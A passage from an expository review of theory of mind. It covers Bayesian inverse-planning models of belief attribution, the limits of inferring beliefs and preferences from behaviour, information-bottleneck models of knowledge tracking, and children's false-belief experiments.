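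The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92. Ying and colleagues also tested several weaker observers. An *omniscient observer*, which marks each statement true or false according to what is in the boxes, reached 0.64. A *non-mentalizing observer*, which ignores the player's moves and gives each statement its prior probability, reached 0.19. An *ignorant observer* has no premises to reason from, so it marks every statement false, and its constant ratings cannot correlate with people's. Another baseline assumed that the player always moves closer to the gem. Because it could not account for detours to fetch a key, it did no better than the non-mentalizing observer.

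The omniscient observer did fairly well because the player knows what is in the boxes. This is the situation Dennett and Bennett warned about, in which the facts are a good guide to the agent's beliefs. The full model also relies on the player's knowledge. It sets the player's belief equal to the true state of the maze at every step, so the player can't be ignorant or wrong, and the observer is uncertain about the player's beliefs only because it is uncertain about the maze. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up model without this restriction. Its ratings closely matched people's for statements about uncertainty, knowledge and false belief, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, two multimodal language models of the time, did not.

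The first study also found a bias in the human ratings. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more possible mazes than "there is a red key in box 1", so it should start out more probable. Participants seemed to ignore this. They rated a statement by how much better it explained the player's moves than its negation did, which amounts to starting every statement at even odds. Someone who judged Sally this way would put the probability that she has a false belief at 0.87 after her walk to box 1, instead of 0.75. Such observers will overrate any belief that was initially improbable.

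*AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to supply terms of the calculation from a written story. The prompt for judging an agent's initial belief includes the rule that if the story does not clearly state that the agent perceived a change, the agent's belief probably does not match the change. This rule about perceptual access does not distinguish a Sally who thinks the marble is still in box 1 from a Sally who has no idea where it is.

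### Reading confidence from a skipped check

Where Sally goes says little about how sure she is, but whether she checks first says more. Suppose she can open only one box. The marble is worth r to her, and her credence that it is in her favoured box is c. If she goes straight there, she can expect to gain cr. If she first pays k for a look that is certain to show her where the marble is, she gains r − k. Looking pays only if r − k is more than cr, which means

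k < (1 − c)r

The right-hand side is what she expects to lose by relying on her own belief. If the prize is 10 and a look costs 2, looking is worthwhile only if her credence is below 0.8. So if Sally doesn't look, her credence is at least 0.8. If she would pay 1 for the same look, her credence is also at most 0.9. An observer can narrow the range further by continuing to change the price.

When looking has no downside, an agent can expect to benefit from it at any credence below 1, so only a completely certain agent would skip it, such as a KD45 agent that can never doubt a particular belief. Real agents also skip such looks out of haste or inattention, so it is safer to treat a skipped look as evidence of certainty rather than proof, and to update on it using Bayes' rule.

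In a variant of the three-box example, Sally could have looked into all the boxes on her way with no extra time or effort, but she opened box 1 without looking first. We assume that she skips the look with probability 0.9 if she has a true or false belief, and 0.2 if she is ignorant. The second row is the first multiplied by these probabilities.

| | Knowledge | False belief | Ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
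| Prior × likelihood of going to box 1 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.067 |
| × likelihood of skipping the look | 0.0225 | 0.243 | 0.013 |
| Posterior | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

When Sally skips the look, the probability that she is ignorant falls from 0.18 to 0.05. The odds of false belief over knowledge stay at 10.8 to 1, because she would be equally confident in either case. The skipped look is therefore evidence that she is confident. To conclude that her belief is false, the observer also needs to see her walk to box 1 and see for itself that the marble is in box 3. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that skips a quick test before declaring a job finished.

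Sally may also skip the look because she doubts it would tell her anything. If she thinks it would work with probability q and otherwise show her nothing, looking is worthwhile only if k < q(1 − c)r. At q = 0.5, skipping the look at a price of 2 implies only a credence of at least 0.6. The observer therefore has to infer both her credence c and her estimate q from one decision.

Adults seem to consider the cost of information when they judge what someone else knows. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger had 40 adults watch an explorer decide whether to collect a map before searching an island for treasure. The participants judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much information the explorer thought the map contained. Their judgments correlated at 0.86 with a model in which agents weigh the information they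 expect to gain against the cost of getting it. An observer who ignored this cost would misjudge what people know because, as Aboody and Jara-Ettinger point out, ignorant people often pass up information that is too costly to get, and knowledgeable people often confirm what they already know when it is convenient.

The way an agent checks can reveal what it is trying to find out. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed people shaking a closed box to work out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Observers then watched two silent videos of the same person and judged which video showed which task. They were right 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. They were still right 64% of the time when every box held the same 20 small cubes, so that differences in the contents could not give the answer away. Observers could also identify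 the task from the movements of people who had guessed wrongly in both rounds. Shaking a box to count its contents is therefore a sign that the person has considered the number but doesn't know it.

### The same choices from different minds

So far Sally's desires have been fixed, or the observer has picked them from a short list. In general, beliefs and desires can trade off against each other. The student at the food trucks will walk around the building if the probability that the Mexican truck is there, multiplied by how much more he would enjoy it than the Korean one, outweighs the effort of the walk. He might go on a slim chance because he craves Mexican food, or go with only a mild preference because he is fairly sure the truck is there. His path therefore limits the product of the probability and the preference, but an observer can't determine either one from the path alone.

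Even if we know that an agent wants money, her bets reveal her credence only if we also know how much the money is worth to her in each outcome. Suppose Sally is indifferent between a ticket that pays one coin if the marble is in the basket and a ticket that pays three coins if it is in the box. If a coin is worth the same to her either way, her credence in the basket is 0.75. If a coin is worth three times as much to her when the marble is in the basket, her credence is 0.5. If it is worth nine times as much, her credence is 0.25. All three combinations of credence and value lead to the same choices between any two such tickets.

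Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. It would be strange in a game with a marble, but it is common elsewhere. A farmer who bets on a drought may expect one, or may just need the money more in a dry year. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls it the main problem for identifying beliefs from preferences, and concludes that a full solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. The usual view in the field has been that choices can identify beliefs only if the agent can influence which state occurs, because its efforts then show which state it prefers. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects that view and argues for a solution even when the agent has no such influence.

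All of this still assumes that the agent is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They described an agent by a *reward function*, which is what it wants, and a *planner*, which is whatever turns its wants into behaviour. Biases and false beliefs are part of the planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Sally's walk to box 1 fits all of these descriptions:

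- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner sends her to box 1 regardless.
- She wants to go to box 1 for its own sake, and her planner is perfectly rational.
- She wants to be anywhere except box 1, and her planner always chooses the worst option.

None of these absurd descriptions mentions a belief about the marble. More observation would not help, because the observer in the proof already knows what the agent will do in every situation. Preferring the simplest description does not help either, because these are about as simple as any that fit, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. Any sensible description also has a counterpart of similar length in which both the desires and the planner are reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible description is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture.

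Yet people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, and that people did not get these from observation alone. The food-truck model makes such assumptions explicit by specifying a rule for choosing actions, a penalty for each step, a line of sight, and a limited set of possible preferences. The quality of the model's posteriors depends on how good these assumptions are.

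### Recovering a world model from a policy

A more recent theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can work out how an environment behaves just from the choices of an agent that is good enough at reaching goals in it. The observer starts with the agent's *policy*, which gives its action for every goal and every history, and recovers a *world model*, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

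The method is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it pursues. Suppose that a lever opens a door with probability 0.35. The agent can succeed by pressing a red button and then having the door open on at most k of the next 20 pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open on more than k of them. A competent agent presses the button for whichever outcome is more likely, which is blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. An observer who varies k and sees where the agent switches can therefore infer that the lever works roughly a third of the time. Doing the same for every action and outcome gives the whole world model.

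If the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For the lever and a flawless agent, the limit is about 0.10 when n is 50 and 0.03 when n is 500.

This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the theorem assumes what they say an observer cannot derive. The observer sets the goal, so there are no desires to infer, and the theorem assumes the agent is competent, which rules out the absurd planners. It also assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other, and a policy with no randomness. The goals must have several steps, because Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent cares only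 about what happens immediately after its first action, its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In practice, the agent can be less competent than the theorem requires. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The theorem is of limited use for telling false belief from ignorance. It recovers the true probabilities because only an agent that has them roughly right could be as competent as the theorem requires. An agent that is badly wrong about the lever will fail at some of the goals, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that allows for error. It assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, and the same procedure then recovers that model, mistakes included. But this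 variant relies on the same assumption as inverse planning, that the agent acts consistently on its beliefs. The theorem also covers only how the world works, not where a marble is now. It assumes that the agent sees everything, so there are no hidden facts for the agent to be wrong about. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The agent must now do more than half as well as the best possible, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of every goal can do half as well without revealing anything. Oddly, the result holds even if the agent can't tell any state from any other. To do well on these goals, the agent only has to commit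 to the more likely half and then move at random for as long as it takes. It therefore needs the right probabilities only for its first choice, and it can succeed without realising it. Cifuentes notes that stating the goals in terms of what the agent observes would avoid this, but then the agent would not need to know the underlying world at all.

An observer who can only watch an agent, and cannot set it new goals, can infer less about its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients. It then meets patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. Two world models fit everything the AI has done and seen. In one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer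 can't tell from the AI's record which model it has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases the record does rule out some choices.

### Separating error from an odd preference

Suppose Sally has gone to box 1 again while the marble is in box 3. She may want the marble and be wrong about where it is. She may know where it is and like box 1. Or she may not know where it is and have guessed. An observer who can change the situation has several ways to find out which explanation is right.

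| Test | Mistaken Sally | Sally who likes box 1 | Ignorant Sally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward her for avoiding the marble | avoids box 1 | still goes to box 1 | picks any box |
| Pay her for naming the marble's place | names box 1 | names box 3 | guesses |
| Sell her a look before she names it | refuses | refuses | buys, if it is cheap enough |
| Show her what is in the boxes | goes to box 3 | still goes to box 1 | goes to box 3 |

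Changing Sally's goal helps distinguish a false belief about the marble from a fondness for box 1, because the belief affects everything she does about the marble, while the fondness affects only what she does about box 1. Her original walk did not favour either explanation. If the goal is reversed so that she wants to avoid the marble, a mistaken Sally might still go to box 1 by accident one time in ten, while a Sally who likes box 1 might go there nine times in ten. With those probabilities, a single trial favours one explanation over the other by 9 to 1.

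The bet works only if she values the prize equally wherever the marble is, and values it more than hiding what she knows. What she gives up to look has to suit the prize, for the reasons given earlier. Showing her the boxes should come last, because it replaces the belief that the other tests measure.

Each test also assumes that Sally's beliefs, and her way of acting on them, stay the same while her goal or her information changes. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, a sufficiently contrived planner could still produce any column of the table, but it would need a separate quirk for each test, whereas a false belief about one marble explains a whole column. An observer who gives such planners a low prior can therefore tell a false belief from a preference for box 1, but no number of tests is enough without some assumption of that kind.

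## When tracking knowledge is cheaper than tracking belief

Inverse planning takes a lot of work because the observer has to keep two pictures of the world, its own and the one it attributes to Sally, and update them separately. The two usually agree, because Sally can see most of what the observer sees, so the observer could save effort by keeping only its own picture and marking which facts in it Sally knows.

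In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021) argue that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief, meaning that it evolved earlier, appears earlier in childhood and takes adults less effort. Phillips and colleagues look for four features to show that observers are attributing knowledge and not something similar.

| Feature of knowledge | Example | What it is distinguished from |
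| --- | --- | --- |
| It is factive | An observer who sees the marble in the box cannot count Sally as knowing that it is in the basket | Belief |
| It is more than true belief | If Anne takes the marble out and puts it back unseen, Sally no longer counts as knowing where it is | True belief |
| Others can know what the observer does not | An observer who cannot see into the containers can still count Sally as knowing which one holds the marble | The observer's own view, projected onto Sally |
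| It is not tied to one sense | Sally can know by seeing, hearing, touching or working it out | Seeing |

Apes and monkeys do well on many tests of whether another individual knows something, but mostly do badly on tests of false belief. Children usually pass spoken tests about knowledge at three and about false belief at four or later. Adults doing a second task make systematic errors about where a mistaken agent will look, but not about where a knowing agent will. In an eye-tracking study, autistic people's eye movements differed from non-autistic people's when the agent had a false belief, but not when the agent knew the truth. The evidence that adults track knowledge automatically is weaker. People counting dots make more errors when an irrelevant figure in the scene can see a different number of them, but critics suspect that the figure merely directs people's attention.

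### Belief plus a check

Even if knowledge implies belief, an observer might be able to recognise that an agent knows something without first working out what the agent believes. On the orthodox view, the observer attributes knowledge in two steps, first working out what the agent believes and then checking whether that belief is true and well founded. This view fits the principle that knowledge implies belief, and the long philosophical tradition of analysing knowledge as true belief plus something more.

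The two views predict different response times. If people have to work out a belief before they can judge whether it is knowledge, they should be quicker to judge what someone thinks than what someone knows. Phillips, Knobe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief*, tested this on about 700 English speakers. In one story, Mira points her telescope at a bright dot, which is Neptune. Depending on the version, she has followed her astronomy book correctly, ignored it, or misread it and so taken the dot for Mercury. Participants then judged as quickly as they could whether one of two sentences was true, either "Mira knows she is looking at Neptune" or "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune".

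Correct answers took an average of 2,508 milliseconds for "knows" and 2,587 for "thinks", whereas the orthodox view predicts that "thinks" would be faster. The gap was larger in French (2,565 against 2,730 milliseconds), even though the French verb for "think" is more common than the one for "know". People were also quicker to judge other factive verbs, such as "realize" and "recognize", than non-factive ones, such as "believe" and "guess".

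The English result varied with Mira's state. When she had a false belief, the difference was not statistically significant. When she had a true belief, the difference may have come from the wording, because it sounds odd to say that someone "thinks" something she plainly knows. Phillips and colleagues had other participants rate how odd each sentence sounded, and the difference in the true-belief stories disappeared after they adjusted for these ratings. The clearest remaining difference was in the stories where Mira was ignorant, and there the correct answer was "false" for both verbs.

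A defender of the orthodox view can explain that remaining difference. If knowledge requires belief, truth and good grounds, a reader can reject "Mira knows" as soon as any one of them is missing. Mira ignored her book, so she obviously has no good grounds, and the reader only has to work out what she thinks in order to reject "Mira thinks". The response times therefore count against the idea that people *always* work out a belief first, but they don't show that people can credit someone with knowledge without doing so. Brain imaging may be better evidence. Gonzalez, Armary and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge without belief* that a neural response that occurs when people evaluate beliefs is absent when they make similar evaluations of knowledge.

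People sometimes attribute knowledge while denying belief. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2010) challenges the assumption that knowing something entails believing it. In one of its stories, Kate has studied hard for a history exam but does not trust her memory. She decides to "just guess" the year Queen Elizabeth died, and writes the correct answer, 1603. Most participants said Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, but only a small minority said she believed it. This is hard to explain if attributing knowledge requires attributing belief, although some participants may have taken "believe" to mean "feel sure".

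### Why knowledge might be easier

Knowledge may be easier to attribute than false belief because it agrees with what the observer already thinks. Westra points out in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?* that this explanation would undermine the thesis that knowledge is easier to attribute than belief. True beliefs also agree with the observer's view, so every result could be redescribed as showing that true beliefs are easier to attribute than false ones.

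Agreement with the observer's view can't be what makes knowledge easy to track, because observers often fail to track beliefs that are only accidentally true. When an experimenter takes an object out and puts it back while an agent isn't looking, chimpanzees, rhesus monkeys and children aged four to six often fail to predict that the agent will go to the right place. They succeed when the agent watches, even though the agent's belief is true in both cases.

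Westra suggests that knowledge is easier to track than belief because of how the observer stores the information. When Sally knows where the marble is, the observer can link her to its own record of the marble, and any change they both see updates both that record and what the observer attributes to her. When her belief is true only by luck, the link is unsafe and the observer has to keep a separate record for her, just as it does when she is wrong. If so, knowledge should lose its advantage whenever it also needs a separate record. For example, Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. On Westra's account, judging what she knows about him should be about as hard as judging what she believes.

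Nagel explains the content of an attributed belief by what the agent knows or used to know. The observer attributes to Sally the belief that the marble is in the basket because she used to know it was there. Nagel calls such a belief an "after-effect of knowing", because Sally goes on acting as she did when she knew. Similarly, when a child sees a sweet packet that really contains pencils, the observer works out the child's false belief from the child's knowledge that this is a sweet packet and that such packets usually hold sweets. If Nagel is right, an observer that can't attribute knowledge would have trouble working out which false belief to attribute, so even success on a false-belief test would depend partly on tracking knowledge.

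### A model of an observer with limited capacity

In *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) modelled mathematically how tracking knowledge can take fewer cognitive resources than tracking belief. They asked what an observer should record about an agent if the observer can record only a little.

The agent is looking for an item hidden in one of N closed boxes. The model has five variables, whose letters are unrelated to those in the food-truck formula.

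- A is 1 if the agent sees the item go into its first box, and 0 if not.
- D is 1 if the item then moves without the agent's knowledge, and 0 if not. Its new box is picked at random, and can be the one it just left.
- B is the first box.
- S is the box where the item ends up.
- Y is the box the agent chooses.

An agent that saw the hiding never suspects a move. With three boxes, it goes back to box B about 91% of the time and otherwise goes to another box by mistake. An agent that did not see the hiding picks a box at random. The agent has knowledge when A = 1 and D = 0, and is ignorant when A = 0. When A = 1 and D = 1, it has a false belief if S differs from B and an accidentally true belief if S equals B.

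The observer can see all of this except Y, which it has to predict. It compresses A, D and B, together called X, into a record Z, and then predicts Y from Z and S. Quillien and Taylor-Davies searched for the compression rule that solves this problem:

maximise I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

I(X; Z) is the *mutual information* between X and Z, which measures how much the record reveals about the scene. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. C is the observer's capacity. I(Y; Z | S) is how much the record improves the prediction for an observer that already knows where the item is. The observer should keep whatever improves its predictions most without exceeding its capacity. Information theorists call this an *information bottleneck* problem because everything the observer uses from X has to pass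 through Z.

S does not count towards the budget. The observer may want the item for itself, so it would track the item even if no one else were around, and it can reuse that record without using more capacity. Storing B is therefore a poor use of capacity, because B is the same as S unless the item has moved.

Evolution, development or learning could have produced a good rule over time that the observer only has to follow, so the model does not require any animal to solve this equation.

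### What three observers predict

The main simulations use three boxes, with Pr(A) = 0.2 and Pr(D) = 0.05, and compare observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1 bit. The table shows the probability each observer assigns to the agent going to the item's real place, calculated by solving the model's equations for these settings. The last column also gives the agent's true probabilities of going there.

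| Agent's state | Share of scenes | Capacity 0 | Capacity 0.5 | Capacity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 19% | 0.44 | about 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Ignorance | 80% | 0.44 | about 0.35 | 0.33 |
| False belief | 0.67% | 0.44 | about 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Accidentally true belief | 0.33% | 0.44 | about 0.35 | 0.91 |

The observer with no capacity can't tell one scene from another. It always rates the real place as most likely, because agents go there most often overall. Its best guess about a knowing agent is therefore right, even though it can't distinguish knowledge from anything else.

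At a capacity of 0.5, the best rule uses just two records. They were not built into the model, but they are easy to interpret as "knows", used when A = 1 and D = 0, and "ignorant", used for everything else. The observer expects the agent to go to S after the first record and expects almost anything after the second. Using the two records without error would take about 0.70 bits per scene, more than the capacity allows, so the observer sometimes records a knowing agent as ignorant. This lowers its prediction for knowledge from 0.91 to about 0.8.

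The observer gives a mistaken agent the "ignorant" record because a separate record would take more bits than the improvement in prediction justifies. To predict where a mistaken agent will go, the observer would need to record B every time the agent saw the item hidden. This would take about 1.04 bits per scene and improve the prediction only in the 1% of scenes where the item then moved. Two error-free records already give about 94% of the improvement that any record could give. The "ignorant" record also suits a mistaken agent fairly well. After a random move, the item's real location gives no information about where the agent will go, just as when the agent never saw the item hidden. The observer therefore gives the old box about the same chance as a box that never held the item. Quillien and Taylor-Davies compare this with reports that monkeys watching a mistaken agent are equally surprised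 by every choice.

When the agent's belief is accidentally true, the observer with a capacity of 0.5 does worse than the one with none. The agent goes to the real place 91% of the time. The observer with no capacity gives this a probability of 0.44, because it always favours the real place. The other observer stops favouring it whenever the item moves unseen. This usually helps, because two out of three such moves put the item in a different box, but it is a mistake when the item goes back where it was. The observer can't make an exception for this case, because A and D have the same values as in a false belief. To tell the two apart, it would have to compare B with S, and it hasn't recorded B.

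With a capacity of 1, the observer gets all four cases right. It could do this by *metarepresentation*, representing how another agent represents the world, including where that agent is wrong. But the perfect rule that needs the least information, about 0.79 bits, is a hybrid. It records "knows" or "ignorant" most of the time, and records what the agent believes mainly when the item has moved unseen. An observer that passes a false-belief test may therefore not be representing beliefs at other times. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest that human adults use a similar mixture. Their model can't be used to tell whether an observer that fails the test is unable to represent beliefs or is saving effort, since either would produce the same errors.

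### When the saving disappears

The argument depends on the observer having information about S without using any capacity. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies ran control simulations in which this information used capacity too, factive tracking disappeared. Observers with little capacity then behaved like noisy versions of the perfect one. They expected a mistaken agent to go to the old box, but with less confidence, and they did exactly as well with false and accidentally true beliefs as with knowledge. So tracking knowledge takes less capacity only because the observer already has the facts, not because the task itself makes beliefs harder to track.

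That assumption is reasonable for food, which the observer may want too, but less so for something only the agent cares about. If the observer has no interest in Sally's marble, it has no record of the marble to reuse, so under the model her false belief should be about as easy to track as her knowledge.

Factive tracking also fails to emerge when false beliefs are common. It does best when items rarely move unseen and agents see the hiding only some of the time. The settings in the table fall within that range, and Quillien and Taylor-Davies found the same pattern of successes and failures at most of the other settings they tried there. More boxes also favour factive tracking, because the agent might have more places in mind and each belief takes more bits to record. Quillien and Taylor-Davies did not measure how often real apes or children meet agents with false beliefs, so the model shows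 that factive tracking can be the best policy, not that it is best for any particular species.

Phillips and colleagues explain why knowledge would be basic in a different way: they think the ability to attribute it probably arose for learning from others. An observer who doesn't know where the marble is, but knows that Sally does, can hardly predict where she will go but has a good chance of finding the marble by following her. Quillien and Taylor-Davies tested their observers on this reversed problem of locating the item from the agent's choice. The observer with a capacity of 0.5 did almost as well as possible, although its records had developed only for predicting behaviour. So the ability's usefulness for learning from others doesn't show that it arose for that purpose.

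Beliefs can matter for learning as well. Suppose Bob wrongly thinks that valuable items are red and worthless ones are blue, and you see him go to one of two boxes. You should go to the other box, but you can only work this out if you know what he believes.

The "ignorant" record also leaves out any partial knowledge the agent has. If an agent knows that the item isn't in box C but not whether it is in A or B, it will search A or B. An observer that makes no prediction about ignorant agents will think the agent is just as likely to search C. Researchers still dispute whether monkeys and apes represent ignorance or simply make no prediction.

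Finally, the model does not reproduce the best-known error of young children, who tend to say that a mistaken agent will look where the object really is. At a capacity of 0.5, the model gives the real place a probability of only about 0.35, where chance is 0.33. Strongly favouring the real place would lead to poor predictions in the simulated world, because most agents there are ignorant and often go elsewhere. An observer with no capacity would favour it much more in a world where agents usually see the hiding, giving it a probability of 0.77 at Pr(A) = 0.8. But that observer couldn't tell a knowing agent from an ignorant one, and many three-year-olds can.

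## Experiments with spoken answers in children and adults

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983) found that young children tend to predict that a mistaken agent will look for an object where it really is. They told two stories to children aged three to nine. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi has Sally's role. His mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is out, and the child points to where Maxi will look for it.

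According to the study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three- to four-year-olds chose the original location in both stories, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. A child who guessed would choose it both times in a quarter of cases, so the youngest children had a definite wrong answer rather than guessing. Poor memory explains little of the failure, since four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location only about 20% of the time.

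The stories then continued with the character wanting either to trick a rival or to help a friend, and the child had to say where he would send each of them. To trick the rival, Maxi should name the cupboard he thinks doesn't contain the chocolate, which is where it actually is. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age.

### Ignorance before false belief

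Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner (1986) asked the same children about ignorance and about false belief. One test of this kind uses a Smarties box that holds a pencil instead of sweets. Children are asked whether someone who has not looked inside knows what is in the box, and what that person will think is in it. In the study, children answered correctly about ignorance at an earlier age than about false belief. At around four, many children say that Maxi does not know where his chocolate is, but then say he will look where it actually is.

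Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled the false-belief studies in 2001. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues summarise the results from seven industrialised countries in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (2021). About 50% of children passed at three years and eight months, 75% at five, and 90% at six and a half. The results did not depend on whether the question was about what the agent would think, say or do, or whether the agent was a person or a doll. Children gave the same answer to similar questions 84% of the time, so the 50% pass rate mostly reflects a mixture of children who reliably pass and children who reliably fail, rather than guessing.

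Wellman and David Liu (2004) arranged five abilities in the order in which children usually acquire them. Children understand that

1. people can want different things
2. people can have different beliefs about something when the child does not know who is right
3. someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is in it
4. someone can believe something false
5. someone can feel one thing and show another.

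In the task for the second step, the experimenter tells the child what the agent thinks. The child does not have to work it out, so this step need not contradict the thesis that attributing knowledge comes before attributing belief. Wellman and Liu also compared questions about ignorance and false belief across 22 studies. On average, the pass rate was 15 percentage points higher for ignorance, though the difference ranged from −19 to 44 points.

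Some kinds of ignorance are harder to recognise than others, even in oneself. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape from Metaignorance*, tested 92 children aged three to seven. Even three-year-olds correctly judged that they knew what was in a box when they had seen the object go in, and that they didn't know when they had no idea what it could be. When the children had seen two objects but did not know which one was in the box, only those older than five judged correctly. The younger children may have mistaken having a plausible answer in mind for knowing the answer.

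### A rule that passes without belief

Fabricius and colleagues argue that most children who pass at four or five do not yet understand belief, and use two simpler rules instead.

1. Someone who sees a thing knows about it, and someone who does not see it does not know.
2. Someone who knows gets it right, and someone who does not know gets it wrong.

They call this *perceptual access reasoning*. Maxi can't see the chocolate in the second cupboard, so he doesn't know it is there and will go to the wrong place. Like the cruder idea about Sally in the first section, this gives the right answer when only one place is wrong. The rules also work for the Smarties box. They might even explain the answers about trickery, since a Maxi who gets everything wrong will fail to mislead his rival and fail to help his friend.

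On this account, children who use the rules do not attribute memory to agents. If Maxi leaves and comes back, they judge again whether he can see the chocolate. The cupboard door hides it, so they conclude that he doesn't know where it is, even if he watched his mother move it. If he stays in the room, nothing prompts them to reconsider, and they still think he knows.

The table shows where children should say that the agent will look, depending on how they reason.

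| Test | From the facts alone | From the two rules | From the agent's belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief, two places | real place | old place | old place |
| False belief, three places | real place | either empty place | where the agent last saw the object |
| True belief, agent leaves and returns | real place | empty place | real place |
| Ignorance, two places | real place | empty place | either place |

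The standard test can't distinguish the two rules from belief attribution, but the other three can.

### Three options

In an early study, Fabricius and Khalil (2003) gave 132 five-year-olds tests with a third option. In one, a sponge looked like a rock, and a toy Yogi Bear had pretended that it was his car. The children were asked whether a newcomer who only looked at it would think it was a sponge, a rock or Yogi's car. Across such tests, 61% of the children avoided the true answer, about as many as passed the ordinary test (64%). But only about half of these children chose the false belief and nothing else.

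Perner and Horn (2003) found the opposite, with 90% of the four-and-a-half-year-olds who avoided the true answer choosing the false-belief answer. Fabricius and colleagues then ran seven more studies with small changes to the stories and combined the results with Perner and Horn's. Among children who avoided the true answer, 64% chose the false-belief answer when the question was about a location, 52% did so for boxes with familiar labels, and 88% did so for plain boxes. Children choosing at random between the two wrong answers would score 50%.

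The results for locations ranged from 7% to 100% across the studies. When the object had started out where the agent believed it to be, 90% chose that place, compared with only 39% when it had started out somewhere else. The question was where the agent would look *first*, so some children may have just named the first place in the story. Fabricius and colleagues expected such variation, because a child who has no reason to prefer either of two wrong answers will pick whichever stands out. But that explanation can fit almost any percentage, including the 88% for plain boxes, so the variation is weak evidence for the two rules. It is better evidence that many children had no firm grasp of what the agent believed.

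In another experiment, Fabricius and colleagues asked 40 five-year-olds about both ignorance and false belief in three tests with three options each. Of the children, 80% answered all three ignorance questions correctly, but only 33% answered all three belief questions correctly. This 47-point difference is about three times the earlier average, partly because it counts only children who got all three answers right. Per question, the children were right 93% of the time about ignorance and 64% about belief. That 29-point difference is still nearly double the earlier average, but within the range of the earlier studies.

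### Agents who have no idea

The second rule also implies that an ignorant agent will always be wrong, but such an agent can guess right. Fabricius and colleagues tested this on 76 children aged about four to seven. In one story, Sarah leaves the kitchen before her father puts her toy in one cupboard and then moves it to another. The 49 children who passed two ordinary false-belief tests predicted 76% of the time that an ignorant agent would be wrong. The other 27 did so only 26% of the time, as if they expected ignorant agents to know the facts.

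A forced choice could hide an understanding of guessing, since a child who thinks that Sarah will guess still has to name one cupboard. So the experimenters also gave each child ten tokens to divide between the two answers. Children who passed the false-belief tests still put 64% of their tokens on the wrong answer. Fifteen of the 29 six-and-a-half-year-olds, but only 7 of the 47 younger children, were certain that mistaken agents would be wrong and less certain about ignorant ones, as someone who understands both states should be.

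Other studies have had conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2015) also found that children expect ignorant agents to be wrong, although most six-year-olds, when asked, accepted that the agent might choose the other option. But in a study by Friedman and Petrashek (2009), four- and five-year-olds who had passed a false-belief test tended to expect that a girl who did not know where her dog was would find it. Fabricius and colleagues suggest that these children took the boxes to be the dog's usual hiding places. If so, small details of a story can affect what children expect of an ignorant agent, which makes it less likely that they apply one fixed rule.

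### True beliefs

The most surprising prediction of the two rules is that children will begin to fail true-belief tests at the age when they begin to pass false-belief tests, and will pass them again only later. Fabricius and colleagues gave both kinds of test to 45 children aged about five and a half. In the true-belief test, Sarah watches her father move her toy, leaves, and comes back. More children passed the false-belief test (69%) than the true-belief test (44%).

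Only 8 children passed both tests, while 23 passed only the false-belief test, 12 passed only the true-belief test, and 2 passed neither. If results on the two tests had been unrelated, about 14 children would have passed both.

A further experiment used a story in which the agent wants to put food in a box but must avoid the box with a sick animal in it. Alan Leslie had proposed that children attribute true beliefs by default and must suppress this default to attribute false ones. If so, the extra demand of reasoning about avoidance should disrupt only the false-belief version. Of the 22 children who had passed both standard tests, 14 passed the false-belief version and 15 passed the true-belief version in which the agent leaves and returns, so true beliefs were no easier.

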